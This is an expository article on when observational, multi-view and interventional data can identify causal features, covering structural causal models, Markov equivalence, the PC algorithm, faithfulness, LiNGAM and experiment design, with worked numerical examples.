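# When data can identify causal features: observational, multi-view and interventional evidence

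## What it means for data to identify a causal feature

A causal feature of an outcome is an input that directly helps bring it about. Smoking is a causal feature of lung cancer, while yellowed fingers, which many smokers have, predict the disease without causing it. A statistical model learns to use whatever predicts well in its training data, whether or not it causes the outcome. Those data may be equally consistent with smoking or yellowed fingers being the cause.

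*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem in machine learning with cows and camels. Most training photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show desert, so an image classifier can score well by relying on the landscape, but it then fails to recognize a cow on a beach. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label (the outcome the model has to predict) in training, but its relation to the label can change. Whether anyone could have discovered this from the photographs alone depends on how they were produced, and the theory of causal models makes that question precise.

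### Models, interventions and environments

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term independent of the other noise terms. Take headaches. Let S be the severity of a headache, A whether the sufferer takes aspirin, and R whether the pain lifts within the hour:

S = f(noise), A = g(S, noise), R = h(S, A, noise)

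The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here S → A, S → R and A → R. The standard theory allows no loops, so anyone who knows the equations can generate samples by running them in order, causes first.

An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the rest unchanged. If a researcher tosses a coin to decide who gets a tablet, the equation for A becomes "A = coin" and the arrow S → A disappears. This is a perfect intervention, meaning one that cuts a variable off from all its causes. A rise in the price of aspirin is an imperfect intervention, because people still take more of it for worse headaches but the threshold for taking it moves. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, point to the underlying assumption that changing one equation does not disturb the others. In the aspirin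 example, this means that tablets given in a trial must work the same way as tablets bought in a shop.

An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, a year or a user group, within which data follow one distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues treat each intervention on the model as creating a new environment, so a second hospital with different patients can be treated as an unplanned intervention. The environment label records which environment a sample came from, and it is easily lost. For example, the handwritten digits in the NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, a popular benchmark drawn from that collection, shuffled the samples so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that this shuffling discarded information about what stays the same from writer to writer.

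### Three kinds of data

Observational data are samples that someone recorded without setting the value of any variable. One example is a headache diary that records who took aspirin and who felt better. The diary can make aspirin look useless even if it works, because the people with the worst headaches take the most tablets.

Interventional data are samples recorded after somebody has deliberately changed a variable or the process that produces it, as in the coin-toss trial. The usual notation marks such a change with "do". P(R | A = 1) is the recovery rate among people who happened to take a tablet, and P(R | do(A = 1)) is the rate if everyone were made to take one.

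Counterfactual data describe a single case under two conditions, such as the same headache on the same evening with and without a tablet. A counterfactual pair is two observations of the same case, before and after a change, with everything else held fixed. We can't observe the same evening under both conditions, but two photographs of a desk, taken before and after someone moves the lamp, come close to a counterfactual pair.

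This ranking of seeing, doing and imagining is named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives its main rule, which is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) separates the upper two levels by their direction in time. Interventional questions are usually about what an action would do in the future, while counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in the past if something had been different.

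Experimental data can fail to determine what would have happened to someone had they been treated differently. Suppose a very large trial finds that 75% of sufferers recover with a tablet and 25% recover without it. At least two populations fit these results. In the first, half the members recover only with the tablet, a quarter recover either way and a quarter do not recover at all. In the second, three quarters recover only with the tablet and a quarter recover only without it. If someone took the tablet and recovered, the chance that they would not have recovered without it is two in three in the first population and 100% in the second. A bigger trial would not distinguish the two populations, since both give the same results.

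### Identifiability and estimation

A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would leave only one answer, or one stated class of equivalent answers. Identifiability fails when two models produce the same distribution of data but disagree about the quantity. Estimation is the separate problem of getting close to the answer with the available samples. Better estimates can't make up for a lack of identifiability, just as knowing the sum of two numbers to more decimal places doesn't reveal the numbers.

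Moran and Aragam's smallest causal example has two dependent variables, z₁ and z₂. By the chain rule of probability their joint distribution factorises in two ways:

p(z₁) p(z₂ | z₁) = p(z₂) p(z₁ | z₂)

The left side fits a graph with z₁ → z₂ and the right side fits z₂ → z₁. Perfect knowledge of the joint distribution therefore leaves the direction of the arrow open. (Graphs that imply the same conditional independences, and so stay tied in this way, form a Markov equivalence class.)

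The example illustrates a general result called the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) summarises the theorem as saying that, for a causal model that answers observational questions, one can always find a second model with the same observational answers but different interventional ones. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows how much information can be missing. For a family of models with n yes-or-no variables, someone who has the complete observational distribution can still need extra information that grows with the square of n to state what interventions would do.

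*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) derives such a limit for electronic health records from several sites. The recorded data do not determine how an outcome depends on a patient's hidden physiological state at each site, and more records of the same kind would not change that.

Every claim of identifiability is relative to the models under consideration. Ruling out some models beforehand may let an analyst identify features from data that were not sufficient before. An inductive bias is an assumption, built into a method or model, that favours some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. If the assumption is false, the method can return a wrong answer with high confidence. Identifiability also depends on which answers count as equivalent. A biologist who recovers five hidden processes from gene measurements may not care about their order or units, so a theorem that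 identifies the processes "up to order and scale" is enough for her.

### One table, two stories

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, constructed an example small enough to check by hand. Each record holds a label Y and two features, X1 and X2, all of them 0 or 1. Both label values are equally common. The records come from two sites in equal numbers, but nobody kept the site labels, so an analyst has only the pooled table:

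| Which features match the label | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Both X1 and X2 | 63.75% |
| X1 only | 11.25% |
| X2 only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

In story A, X1 causes the label. The label copies X1 in 75% of cases and takes the opposite value in the rest. X2 then copies the label in 80% of cases at the first site and 90% at the second.

In story B, X2 causes the label, which copies it in 85% of cases. X1 follows the label, matching it in 80% of cases at the first site and 70% at the second.

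The top row of the table is the same under both stories. The errors in the two copying steps are independent, so the rates multiply. Under story A, both features match the label in 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of records at the first site and 0.75 × 0.90 = 67.5% at the second, which average to 63.75%. Under story B, the rates are 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% and 0.85 × 0.70 = 59.5%, which also average to 63.75%. The other three rows also agree. Even with a billion pooled records, an analyst could estimate the four percentages very precisely but could not tell from them which feature causes the label.

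Why this matters becomes clear when the follower's behaviour changes. Suppose that in deployment the following feature matches the label in only 10% of cases, while the causal link stays as it was. Two simple rules then perform as follows:

| Rule | Accuracy in training | Deployment, story A | Deployment, story B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the value of X1 | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| Predict the value of X2 | 85% | 10% | 85% |

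X2 has the higher training accuracy. Choosing it is right in story B, but in story A it does far worse than a coin toss. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) uses the same agreement rates as story A and analyses a predictor that can use both features and minimises squared error on the training sites. When the features conflict, the predictor follows X2. After the shift it is wrong 90% of the time, and its loss is 0.985, compared with 0.5 for a predictor that always outputs zero, midway between the two labels (coded as −1 and 1).

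Relying on predictions only when X1 and X2 agree offers no protection either. In training, when the two features match, they are right about 94% of the time. After the shift in story A, they match in 30% of cases and are right in only a quarter of those. A model calibrated on the training data would still give its answers in those cases about a 94% chance of being right.

Restoring the site labels would in principle separate these two stories, because X1's match rate holds at 75% across the sites in story A and X2's holds at 85% in story B. Lin and colleagues also prove that the ambiguity is general without such labels or some further assumption. Even with the labels, estimation remains a problem. With 20 records per site, the difference between 80% and 90% agreement is smaller than its standard error of about 11 points, so the analyst could hardly tell the stories apart.

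### Causal features and stable features

A stable feature is one whose relation to the label stays the same across environments, whether or not it is a cause. Papers on this subject often use the word "invariant", but with different meanings. Lin and colleagues note that the literature has no single definition and reserve the word for the direct causes of the label, while Kamath and colleagues apply it to a feature that causes nothing.

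In their version, which we call story C, a fair coin flip sets the label, and both features are then noisy copies of it. X1 matches the label 75% of the time everywhere, while X2 matches it 80% of the time at one site and 90% at the other. X1 is still the feature to rely on, though it is now an effect of the label.

Stories A and C give the same table at each site and in the pool, so site labels cannot distinguish them, but an experiment can. If someone forces X1 to be 1 in story A, the label becomes 1 in 75% of cases. In story C, the same action leaves the label at 1 in only half of cases, because the coin has already determined the label. The difference may be harmless for pure forecasting, but changing X1 to change the label works only in story A.

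There is still good reason to look for causes among the stable features. As long as the label's own equation doesn't change, the probability of the label given its direct causes stays the same whatever happens to the other variables. The probability of the label given its effects can change, as a second example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows. X1 has variance σ², the label Y is X1 plus noise of the same variance, and X2 is Y plus noise of variance 1. Regressing Y on X1 gives a slope of 1 for every σ². Regressing Y on X2 gives a slope of σ²/(σ² + ½), which is about 0.95 when σ² is 10 and 0.5 when σ² is ½. This slope changes because the variances of X1 and Y change, even though the equation for X2 stays the same.

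Whether a feature is stable also depends on which environments are available. If story C had a third site where 90% of the labels are 1, the chance that the label is 1 given X1 = 1 would be about 96% there instead of 75%, so X1 would no longer be stable. A cause of the label can also be unstable if the equation that determines the label changes between environments. For example, fertiliser raises crop yields by different amounts on different soils, so in a model that omits soil, the relation between fertiliser and yield will vary from farm to farm.

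The distinction causes the most trouble in image recognition. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) observes that many classifiers solve "anticausal" problems, in which they use effects to predict a cause. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018) describes the ink of a handwritten 7 as the effect of an intention in the writer's brain. *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (2016) gives the example of a car, whose presence in a scene causes wheels to be there too. Wheels are excellent evidence of a car but don't cause its presence, so a classifier strictly limited to causal features could not use them.

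Not everyone accepts that labels cause images. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with an invented dialogue in which one student replies that the pixels cause the label, because people produce labels by looking at the pictures. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes both views of digit recognition. Specifying what the label records settles much of the dispute. An X-ray image causes the label if the label records an annotator's verdict on that image, but if the label records the result of a biopsy on the same patient, the tumour causes both the image and the label.

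Researchers have described Colored MNIST with two different causal stories, even though the benchmark was built by hand. Arjovsky and colleagues derived a label from the digit's shape, flipped it in 25% of cases, and then coloured the image to match the resulting label most of the time. That is story A, with shape as X1 and colour as X2. Kamath and colleagues, in their abstract version of the benchmark, described it as story C. The choice does not matter for prediction, which is their purpose, and no set of passively recorded samples could show it to be wrong.

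Images add another difficulty because the candidate causes do not appear as columns in a table. Moran and Aragam note that intervening on a single pixel is generally meaningless, whereas someone can change the position of an object or the background behind it. Hidden variables like these, which help generate the raw data, are called latent factors, and the unknown map from latent factors to pixels is called the mixing function. Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover the factors and the causal relations between them from the raw observations. A representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates responds to only one factor. Moran and Aragam split the task into two identifiability questions, one about the factors and the mixing function and one about the causal arrows between the factors, and answering one does not answer the other.

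## What passive data reveal about the causal order of measured variables

Different causal graphs imply different patterns of dependence between variables, so passive data can rule out some graphs. Often several remain, as in the running example, where stories A, B and C all fit the pooled table. Sometimes only one remains, and an analyst can then identify a cause without an experiment.

### Chains, forks and colliders

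Uhler and Zhang (2025), in *Causal Structure and Representation Learning with Biomedical Applications*, give the example of ice cream sales and sunburn. Both rise in sunny weather, so they are correlated, although neither causes the other. If we compare only days with the same weather, the correlation disappears. Sales and sunburn are conditionally independent given the weather, which means that once we know the weather, knowing the sales doesn't help us predict sunburn. The graph is a fork, sales ← weather → sunburn. In a chain a → b → c, a and c are likewise dependent, but independent given b.

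A collider is a variable at which two arrows meet, as in a → b ← c. It has the opposite pattern, because its two independent causes become dependent once we know their common effect. Suppose a car fails to start if its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and each happens independently on 10% of mornings. Before trying to start the car, the driver can learn nothing about the battery by checking the tank. But on the 19% of mornings when the car won't start, the chance of a flat battery is 0.10/0.19, or about 53%. If she then finds that the tank is empty, that chance falls back to 10%, and if she finds fuel in it, the chance rises to 100%.

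A rule called d-separation extends this to graphs of any size. It applies to two variables and a set S of other variables whose values we know. A variable in the middle of a chain or fork blocks a path if it belongs to S. A collider blocks a path if neither it nor anything downstream of it belongs to S. If every path between the two variables is blocked, the graph implies that they are independent given S. Downstream variables matter because they give information about the collider. For example, if a driver arrives late for work, the car may well have failed to start.

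### Graphs that fit the same data

Two graphs belong to the same Markov equivalence class if they imply the same independences. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) proves that this happens if and only if the graphs have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same unshielded colliders. An unshielded collider is a variable with two direct causes that have no link between them.

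The proof first shows that independences determine the links. If an arrow joins a and b, no set of other variables can separate them, because the path has no variable in the middle to block it. If no arrow joins them, the direct causes of a and b together block every path. Independences also determine the unshielded colliders. When a and b are both linked to c but not to each other, every set that separates a from b leaves out c if c is a collider and includes it otherwise. The last part of the proof shows that two graphs with the same links and unshielded colliders have the same independences, even if other arrows differ in direction, because every open path in one graph has a matching open path in the other.

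In the running example the graphs are as follows:

- Story A: X1 → Y → X2
- Story B: X2 → Y → X1
- Story C: X1 ← Y → X2

All three graphs have the same two links and no collider, so they form one Markov equivalence class. The only other graph with these links is X1 → Y ← X2. Under that graph, X1 and X2 would be independent and would match in 50% of records, but they match in 67.5% of the pooled records, which rules it out. Passive data cannot determine whether X1 causes the label, because the three remaining graphs differ on this point.

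Measuring more variables can reveal which feature is causal. Suppose story A is true and the analyst also records W1 and W2, two independent causes of X1 that affect the label only through X1. The data then show a collider at X1, W1 → X1 ← W2. If the label caused X1, W1 and the label would also form a collider there, and W1 would be independent of the label. But W1 and the label are dependent in story A, so the arrow must run from X1 to the label. The other arrow must run from the label to X2, because the reverse would make the label a collider, which the table has already excluded. The analyst has identified a causal feature from passive data alone, but only because she happened to measure the right additional variables.

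### The PC algorithm on three variables

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, turns this theory into a procedure that we can run on the pooled table.

1. Link every pair: X1–Y, X2–Y and X1–X2.
2. Test each pair for independence, with and without the third variable held fixed, and delete the link if a test finds independence. X1 matches Y in 75% of records, X2 matches Y in 85%, and X1 matches X2 in 67.5%. Independence would give 50%, so all three links survive the simple tests. With Y held fixed, X1 and X2 become independent: 0.75 × 0.85 is 63.75%, exactly the share of records in which both match the label. The algorithm deletes X1–X2 and records Y as the variable that separated them. The other two links survive.
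3. Look for colliders. Y is the common neighbour of the unlinked pair X1 and X2. It would be a collider if it had not been needed to separate them, but it was, so no arrows go in.

The output is X1 — Y — X2, with the direction of both edges undetermined. On the car data, the same steps recover the whole graph from only three variables. Battery and tank are unconditionally independent, so the algorithm deletes the edge between them without conditioning on whether the car starts. It then draws an arrow from each into that variable.

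In larger graphs, a last step orients any link whose opposite direction would create a loop or a collider that the tests did not find. Uhler and Zhang note that these rules are complete, meaning that they orient every link that has the same direction in all graphs in the class. Let s be the size of the largest group of variables that are all connected to one another by undirected links. With fewer than 2ˢ − s − 1 independence tests, some graph from another class is still consistent with all the results. A group of ten therefore requires at least 1,013 tests, each of which can give a wrong result.

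### Faithfulness and near-cancellation

PC treats independence as evidence that a link is absent. This requires an assumption called faithfulness, which is that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. It fails when influences along different paths cancel. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, illustrate it with three variables, all linked, and independent Gaussian noise terms of variance 1:

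X1 = noise, X2 = a·X1 + noise, X3 = b·X1 + c·X2 + noise

The covariance of X1 and X2 given X3 is proportional to bc − a, so it is zero when b and c are both 0.5 and a is 0.25. PC then deletes the real link between X1 and X2 and returns X1 — X3 — X2. In every graph this result represents, X3 causes at least one of the other two variables, but in the true graph it causes neither.

The usual defence is that such coincidences have probability zero if a, b and c are drawn at random from a continuous range. Uhler and colleagues accept this but point out that an analyst with finite data can't distinguish an exact cancellation from a near one. The sampling error of a correlation is about 1/√n for n samples, so correlations much smaller than that look like zero. A finite-sample guarantee needs strong faithfulness, under which every correlation that the graph does not force to zero exceeds some threshold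 λ.

They tested how often this holds by generating random graphs with link strengths drawn evenly between −1 and 1. With ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, these are the shares that violated strong faithfulness:

| Threshold λ | Sample size at which 1/√n equals λ | Share of models in violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | nearly all |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | about 90% |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | about 70% |

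A violation here means that at least one correlation is too small, and ten variables have 11,520 correlations if every possible conditioning set counts. PC doesn't need all of them, but the shares in violation fell only slightly when Uhler and colleagues counted only the correlations that matter for finding the links. Stronger links reduce violations in sparse graphs but hardly at all in dense ones, where influences can cancel along more routes. If one cause acts on an outcome through eight separate intermediates, their lower bound on the share in violation is 64% even for λ = 0.001. The measure-zero argument is therefore of little use with real data unless the graph is close to a tree and its links are strong.

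### When noise reveals the direction

Two linked variables with nothing else measured give PC nothing to work with. If the relation is linear and the noise Gaussian, no other method can find the direction either. Let X be Gaussian with variance 1, and let

Y = X + N

where N is independent Gaussian noise, also of variance 1. Y then has variance 2. Someone who believes that Y causes X can write

X = ½Y + M, with M = X − ½Y = ½X − ½N

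The covariance of M with Y is ½Var(X) − ½Var(N), which is zero. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so M can serve as the noise term and the reversed equation is a valid causal model. Both models give exactly the same distribution. Other slopes and variances only change the reverse slope, which is b·Var(X)/(b²·Var(X) + Var(N)) for Y = bX + N.

Now let X and N be fair coin flips with values 1 and −1. The equations stay the same, and there are four equally likely cases:

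| X | N | Y = X + N | M = X − ½Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

M is still uncorrelated with Y but no longer independent of it, because M is always 0 when Y is 2 or −2 and never 0 when Y is 0. No linear model from Y to X has independent noise, so the direction must be X → Y. This is an instance of the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. M and Y are both mixtures of the same two independent sources, X and N, and two such mixtures can be independent only if the sources are Gaussian.

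In the two-variable case of LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, the analyst fits a regression in each direction and keeps the one whose residuals are independent of the predictor. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) lists LiNGAM's assumptions as linear effects, non-Gaussian noise, faithfulness and no hidden common causes. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) states, without assuming faithfulness, that every model in the class can be learned from observational data.

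A nonlinear relation can reveal the causal direction even when the noise is Gaussian. Suppose Y = X³ + N, where N is Gaussian noise independent of X. When Y is plotted against X, the points form a band around the curve with roughly constant vertical thickness, but the band is horizontally thinner where the curve is steeper. The slope is 3 at X = 1 and 12 at X = 2, so the band is about four times as thick horizontally at the first point as at the second. The errors in predicting X from Y therefore vary in size with Y. This is inconsistent with an additive noise model in which Y causes X, because such models assume that the effect is a function of the cause plus noise independent of the cause. If the noise in the true process grows with X, this assumption is false, and a method that relies on it may find no direction or the wrong one.

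Even an assumption of this kind doesn't determine the causal direction in the running example. In story A, the label is a copy of X1 with 25% of values flipped at random. Because X1 is a fair coin, the flips are also independent of the label, so X1 can equally be described as a copy of the label with 25% of values flipped at random. If X1 were 1 in 90% of records, the assumption would distinguish the two directions. Flips would then account for about 4% of the records with label 1 and 75% of those with label 0, so a model in which the label causes X1 would need flips that depend on the label.

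### Benchmarks that give away the order

An analyst who knows that the noise terms have equal variance can also identify the causal order in the Gaussian case. In the example above, the noise variances are 1 and 1 for X → Y but 2 and ½ for Y → X, so only X → Y fits the assumption. But recording X in units half as large doubles every value of X. The variances become 4 and 1 for X → Y and 2 and 2 for Y → X, so the equal-variance assumption now leads to the wrong direction.

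Reisach and colleagues found that differences in variance had inflated the results of several causal discovery methods. Researchers usually test such methods on simulated data because they know the true graph. In a typical simulation, each variable combines the effects of its causes with its own noise, so variances tend to grow along the causal order. Reisach and colleagues define varsortability as the share of directed paths that run from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. In their linear simulations, which followed common practice, varsortability averaged above 0.94, compared with a chance level of 0.5.

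A deliberately crude method, which sorts variables by variance and regresses each on those before it, matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent methods that search for a graph by continuous optimisation. Rescaling every variable to variance 1 made NOTEARS perform far worse. Simulations with curved relations were also easy to solve by sorting on variance. In one set of sparse graphs, the graphs produced this way would get an average of 7.7 intervention effects wrong, compared with 27.9 for a random order.

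On a real dataset of protein signals in cells, varsortability was 0.57, and the consistent advantage seen in the simulations disappeared. Effects need not vary more than their causes. The paper's example is a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the throw lands from the target. Both distances are measured in centimetres, but the effect may well have the smaller variance.

Rescaling the variables does not remove every clue to their causal order. In a chain where each variable equals the previous one plus noise of variance 1, the correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.82, 0.87 and so on. They rise in the causal direction, and rescaling leaves them unchanged. PC would correctly leave this chain without arrows, but a method tuned to such simulations could orient it and appear to identify more than the theory allows. The same risk applies to models that learn causal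 discovery from simulated examples. *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trains its model to predict only the identifiable parts of a graph, on the grounds that the data have no stable association with the other arrows.

### Hidden common causes

The methods so far mostly assume that no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones. Without that assumption, the running example has more possible explanations. Suppose X1 and the label each copy a hidden coin H correctly about 85% of the time, and X2 copies the label as in story A. X1 and the label still agree in 75% of records and the pooled table is the same as before, but X1 is now neither a cause nor an effect of the label.

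Verma and Pearl extended their theory to such cases, with some positive results. Suppose a affects b, d affects c, and a hidden variable affects both b and c. Independence tests then reveal colliders at b and c, so their procedure puts an arrowhead at each end of the link between b and c. These arrowheads mean that neither variable can cause the other, so the double-headed link is evidence of a hidden common cause.

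Passive data can also identify some arrows when hidden variables are allowed. A variable is called a genuine cause of another if it is a cause in every model consistent with the data, including models with hidden variables. X1 is a genuine cause of the label in the version of story A with W1 and W2. If X1 and the label were linked only by a hidden variable, X1 would be a collider on the path from W1 to the label, so W1 would be independent of the label. But W1 and the label are dependent in the data.

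LiNGAM offers partial protection against a hidden common cause of two variables. If the hidden variable affects both linearly and the sources are non-Gaussian, regressing either variable on the other leaves a residual that is statistically dependent on the regressor. With enough data, the analyst can therefore tell that the model is wrong, but not whether either variable also affects the other.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

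*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, by Bareinboim and colleagues, proves the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost every structural causal model, observational data leave some question about interventions open, and experimental data leave some question about counterfactuals open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly one half.

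Experimental data can sometimes determine counterfactuals. If X is a fair coin and Y always copies it, experiments show that Y takes whatever value X is forced to take, so we know what Y would have been in any individual case had X been different. Passive data alone, however, never determine the effects of interventions. Whenever the measured variables are dependent, a rival model in which a single hidden variable sets all of them can produce exactly the same data. In that model, intervening on one measured variable changes none of the others.

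If the variables are independent, the rival model has to hide an effect. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example that amounts to four equally large groups of patients:

| Takes the drug if left alone | Recovers if left alone | Recovers if made to take the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes |

Giving everyone the drug would raise recovery from 50% to 75%, because it helps only patients who never choose to take it. The drug looks useless in the records, where the recovery rate is 50% both for patients who take it and for those who don't.

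The theorem does not make causal inference from passive data impossible, as the paper states explicitly. It covers all causal models, including those with arbitrary hidden variables, whereas PC and LiNGAM get their answers by excluding some of these models beforehand. It also does not show that the open question is the one an analyst cares about.

It does limit how far data can justify such exclusions. Ibeling and Icard prove a related result for the upper step: no amount of data could verify an assumption strong enough to derive counterfactuals from experiments in general, even if the analyst knows the variables' order in time. A similar limit applies to passive data, because the model with a single hidden variable can reproduce any distribution, including one in which LiNGAM's residuals are independent in exactly one direction. A failure to fit in either direction is therefore evidence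 against LiNGAM's assumptions, but a perfect fit in one direction does not prove them.

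## How experiments settle the causal order of measured variables

An experiment can distinguish between stories A, B and C where passive data cannot, because the effects of setting a variable depend on which way its arrows point.

### Removing the arrows into a variable

A perfect intervention deletes only the arrows that point into the variable it sets. Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, call the resulting graph the intervention graph. In story A, X1 → Y → X2, setting X2 leaves only X1 → Y. Setting X1 deletes nothing, because X1 has no causes in the graph.

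Setting a variable removes the arrows into it only if whatever sets it is independent of the other relevant variables. If a doctor gives tablets to the patients she thinks need them most, the treatment depends on her judgement, which depends on how ill the patients are. Randomisation avoids this dependence. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) traces the idea to Fisher, who suggested in the 1930s drawing the treatment's value from a known probability distribution independent of all the other variables.

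Assigning treatment by coin toss also removes the arrows from hidden causes to the treatment, because the toss is independent of them. The experimenter doesn't need to know what they are. A hidden variable may still affect the outcome, but on average it is equally common in the two treatment groups, so it can't create a correlation between treatment and outcome. In the version of the running example with a hidden coin H, X1 and the label agree in 75% of passive records only because both copy H. If the analyst sets X1 by tossing a separate coin, agreement falls to 50%.

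### Two experiments on the running example

Suppose the analyst can set either feature at random and then record the label. The table shows how often the label agrees with the feature she sets:

| Feature set at random | Story A: X1 → Y → X2 | Story B: X2 → Y → X1 | Story C: X1 ← Y → X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X2 | 50% | 85% | 50% |
| X1 | 75% | 50% | 50% |

When an experiment sets a feature, the label agrees with it as often as in passive observation if the feature causes the label, and only by chance if it doesn't. The experiment on X2 therefore distinguishes story B from A and C, and the experiment on X1 then distinguishes A from C.

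The hidden-coin version also gives 50% in both experiments, so that result shows only that neither feature causes the label. To distinguish story C from the hidden-coin version, the analyst would have to set the label. X1 would then match the label in 75% of trials in story C, but in 50% if a hidden coin drives both.

Setting the label would also separate stories A, B and C in a single experiment, because only the features it causes would still vary with it. Eberhardt (2012) makes this point for any three graphs of this shape in *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery*. In many applications, though, nobody can set the label. For example, a researcher can alter an X-ray image but can't randomly assign who has a tumour.

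These experiments need few trials. Suppose the analyst sets X2 in 20 trials and chooses story B over story A if the label agrees at least 14 times. Under story A she expects 10 agreements, and the chance of 14 or more is 5.8%. Under story B she expects 17, and the chance of 13 or fewer is 2.2%.

Experiments on X1 need more trials because 75% is closer to chance. With 20 trials and a cut-off of 13, the two error rates are about 13% and 10%. With 50 trials and a cut-off of 32, both fall to about 3%.

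### How many experiments are enough

For larger graphs, Eberhardt and colleagues worked out how many different experiments a researcher needs, assuming that each has enough trials to give a clear answer. They consider one pair of variables at a time. An experiment can do one of three things for a pair:

- If it randomises one variable and not the other, it is a directional test. When the two stay dependent whatever other variables the researcher holds fixed, the randomised variable directly causes the other. Otherwise, either the arrow runs the opposite way or there is no arrow.
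- If it randomises neither, it is an adjacency test, which shows whether there is a link but may not show its direction.
- If it randomises both, it gives no information about that pair.

Holding other variables fixed matters because one variable can affect another indirectly. In story A, setting X1 affects X2 only through the label, so a researcher who didn't hold the label fixed could mistake X1 for a direct cause of X2.

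In the worst case, each pair of variables needs either one directional and one adjacency test, or two directional tests in opposite directions. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough for N variables when N > 2. The researcher randomises every variable except one, each in its own experiment. Each pair of randomised variables then gets a directional test in both directions. Each pair that includes the remaining variable gets a directional test when she randomises the other member, and an adjacency test when she randomises a third variable. With only N − 2 experiments, she would leave two variables unrandomised, and the direction of an arrow between them could remain undetermined. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004), in *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, show that choosing each experiment in light of earlier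 results does not lower this worst-case number.

The number falls sharply if one experiment can randomise many variables independently. For eight variables, A to H, four experiments replace seven:

| Experiment | Variables set at random |
|---|---|
| 1 | E, F, G, H |
| 2 | C, D, G, H |
| 3 | B, D, F, H |
| 4 | none |

For any two variables, at least one of the first three experiments sets one and leaves the other alone. But all three set H, so if H turns out not to affect A, the researcher still can't tell whether A causes H or the two have no link. She needs the passive data from the fourth round to find out. With only seven variables, she can leave H out, and three experiments are enough.

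In general, finding the causal order of N variables takes at most log₂ N experiments, rounded down, plus one. If a researcher can set at most two of the eight variables at a time, a variant of the same argument gives five experiments. For the roughly 20,000 human genes, the formula gives 15 experiments instead of 19,999, but each experiment would have to randomise about half the genes at once. Eberhardt and colleagues also caution that suppressing a gene is not the same as randomising its activity.

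These numbers hold under the assumption that there are no hidden common causes, feedback loops or bias in which samples enter the data. All samples must also come from one causal graph, and the independences in the data must match that graph exactly. The numbers don't account for the cost of trials, so a few complicated experiments may be more expensive than many simple ones.

However, these numbers are worst cases. They apply when every pair of variables has a link and each variable the researcher randomises is an effect of all those she hasn't yet randomised. Passive data often rule this out beforehand. Eberhardt conjectures that, once the Markov equivalence class is known, the number of experiments required is log₂ of the size of its largest group of mutually connected variables, rounded up. In the running example that group has two members, so the conjecture gives one experiment, which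 sets the label.

Randomising a variable removes the influence of hidden common causes on it, but they can still affect how many experiments are needed. The adjacency test can fail because two variables that the researcher does not set may be dependent only through a hidden cause. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that N single-variable experiments, or 2 log₂ N larger ones, would still be enough. But *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* constructs two models with hidden variables u and v that give identical results in every possible experiment on the measured variables x, y and z. In one of them x directly causes z, but an experimenter would have to set u and v as well to show this.

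### Interventional equivalence classes

A researcher can often run only some of these experiments. Two graphs belong to the same interventional equivalence class, for a given list of experiments, if they can produce the same distributions in all of them. Hauser and Bühlmann prove that, for perfect interventions, this holds exactly when the two graphs have the same links and the same unshielded colliders, as with passive data, and still have the same links as each other after each experiment deletes arrows.

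The running example has these links left after each intervention:

| Graph | X2 set | X1 set | Label set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | X1–Y | X1–Y, Y–X2 | Y–X2 |
| Story B | X1–Y, Y–X2 | Y–X2 | X1–Y |
| Story C | X1–Y | Y–X2 | X1–Y, Y–X2 |

With passive data alone, the three graphs form one class, {A, B, C}. Adding the experiment on X2 splits it into {A, C} and {B}, since A and C have the same entry in that column. Adding the experiment on X1 puts each graph in its own class. Setting the label separates all three graphs in a single experiment, because their entries in the last column all differ.

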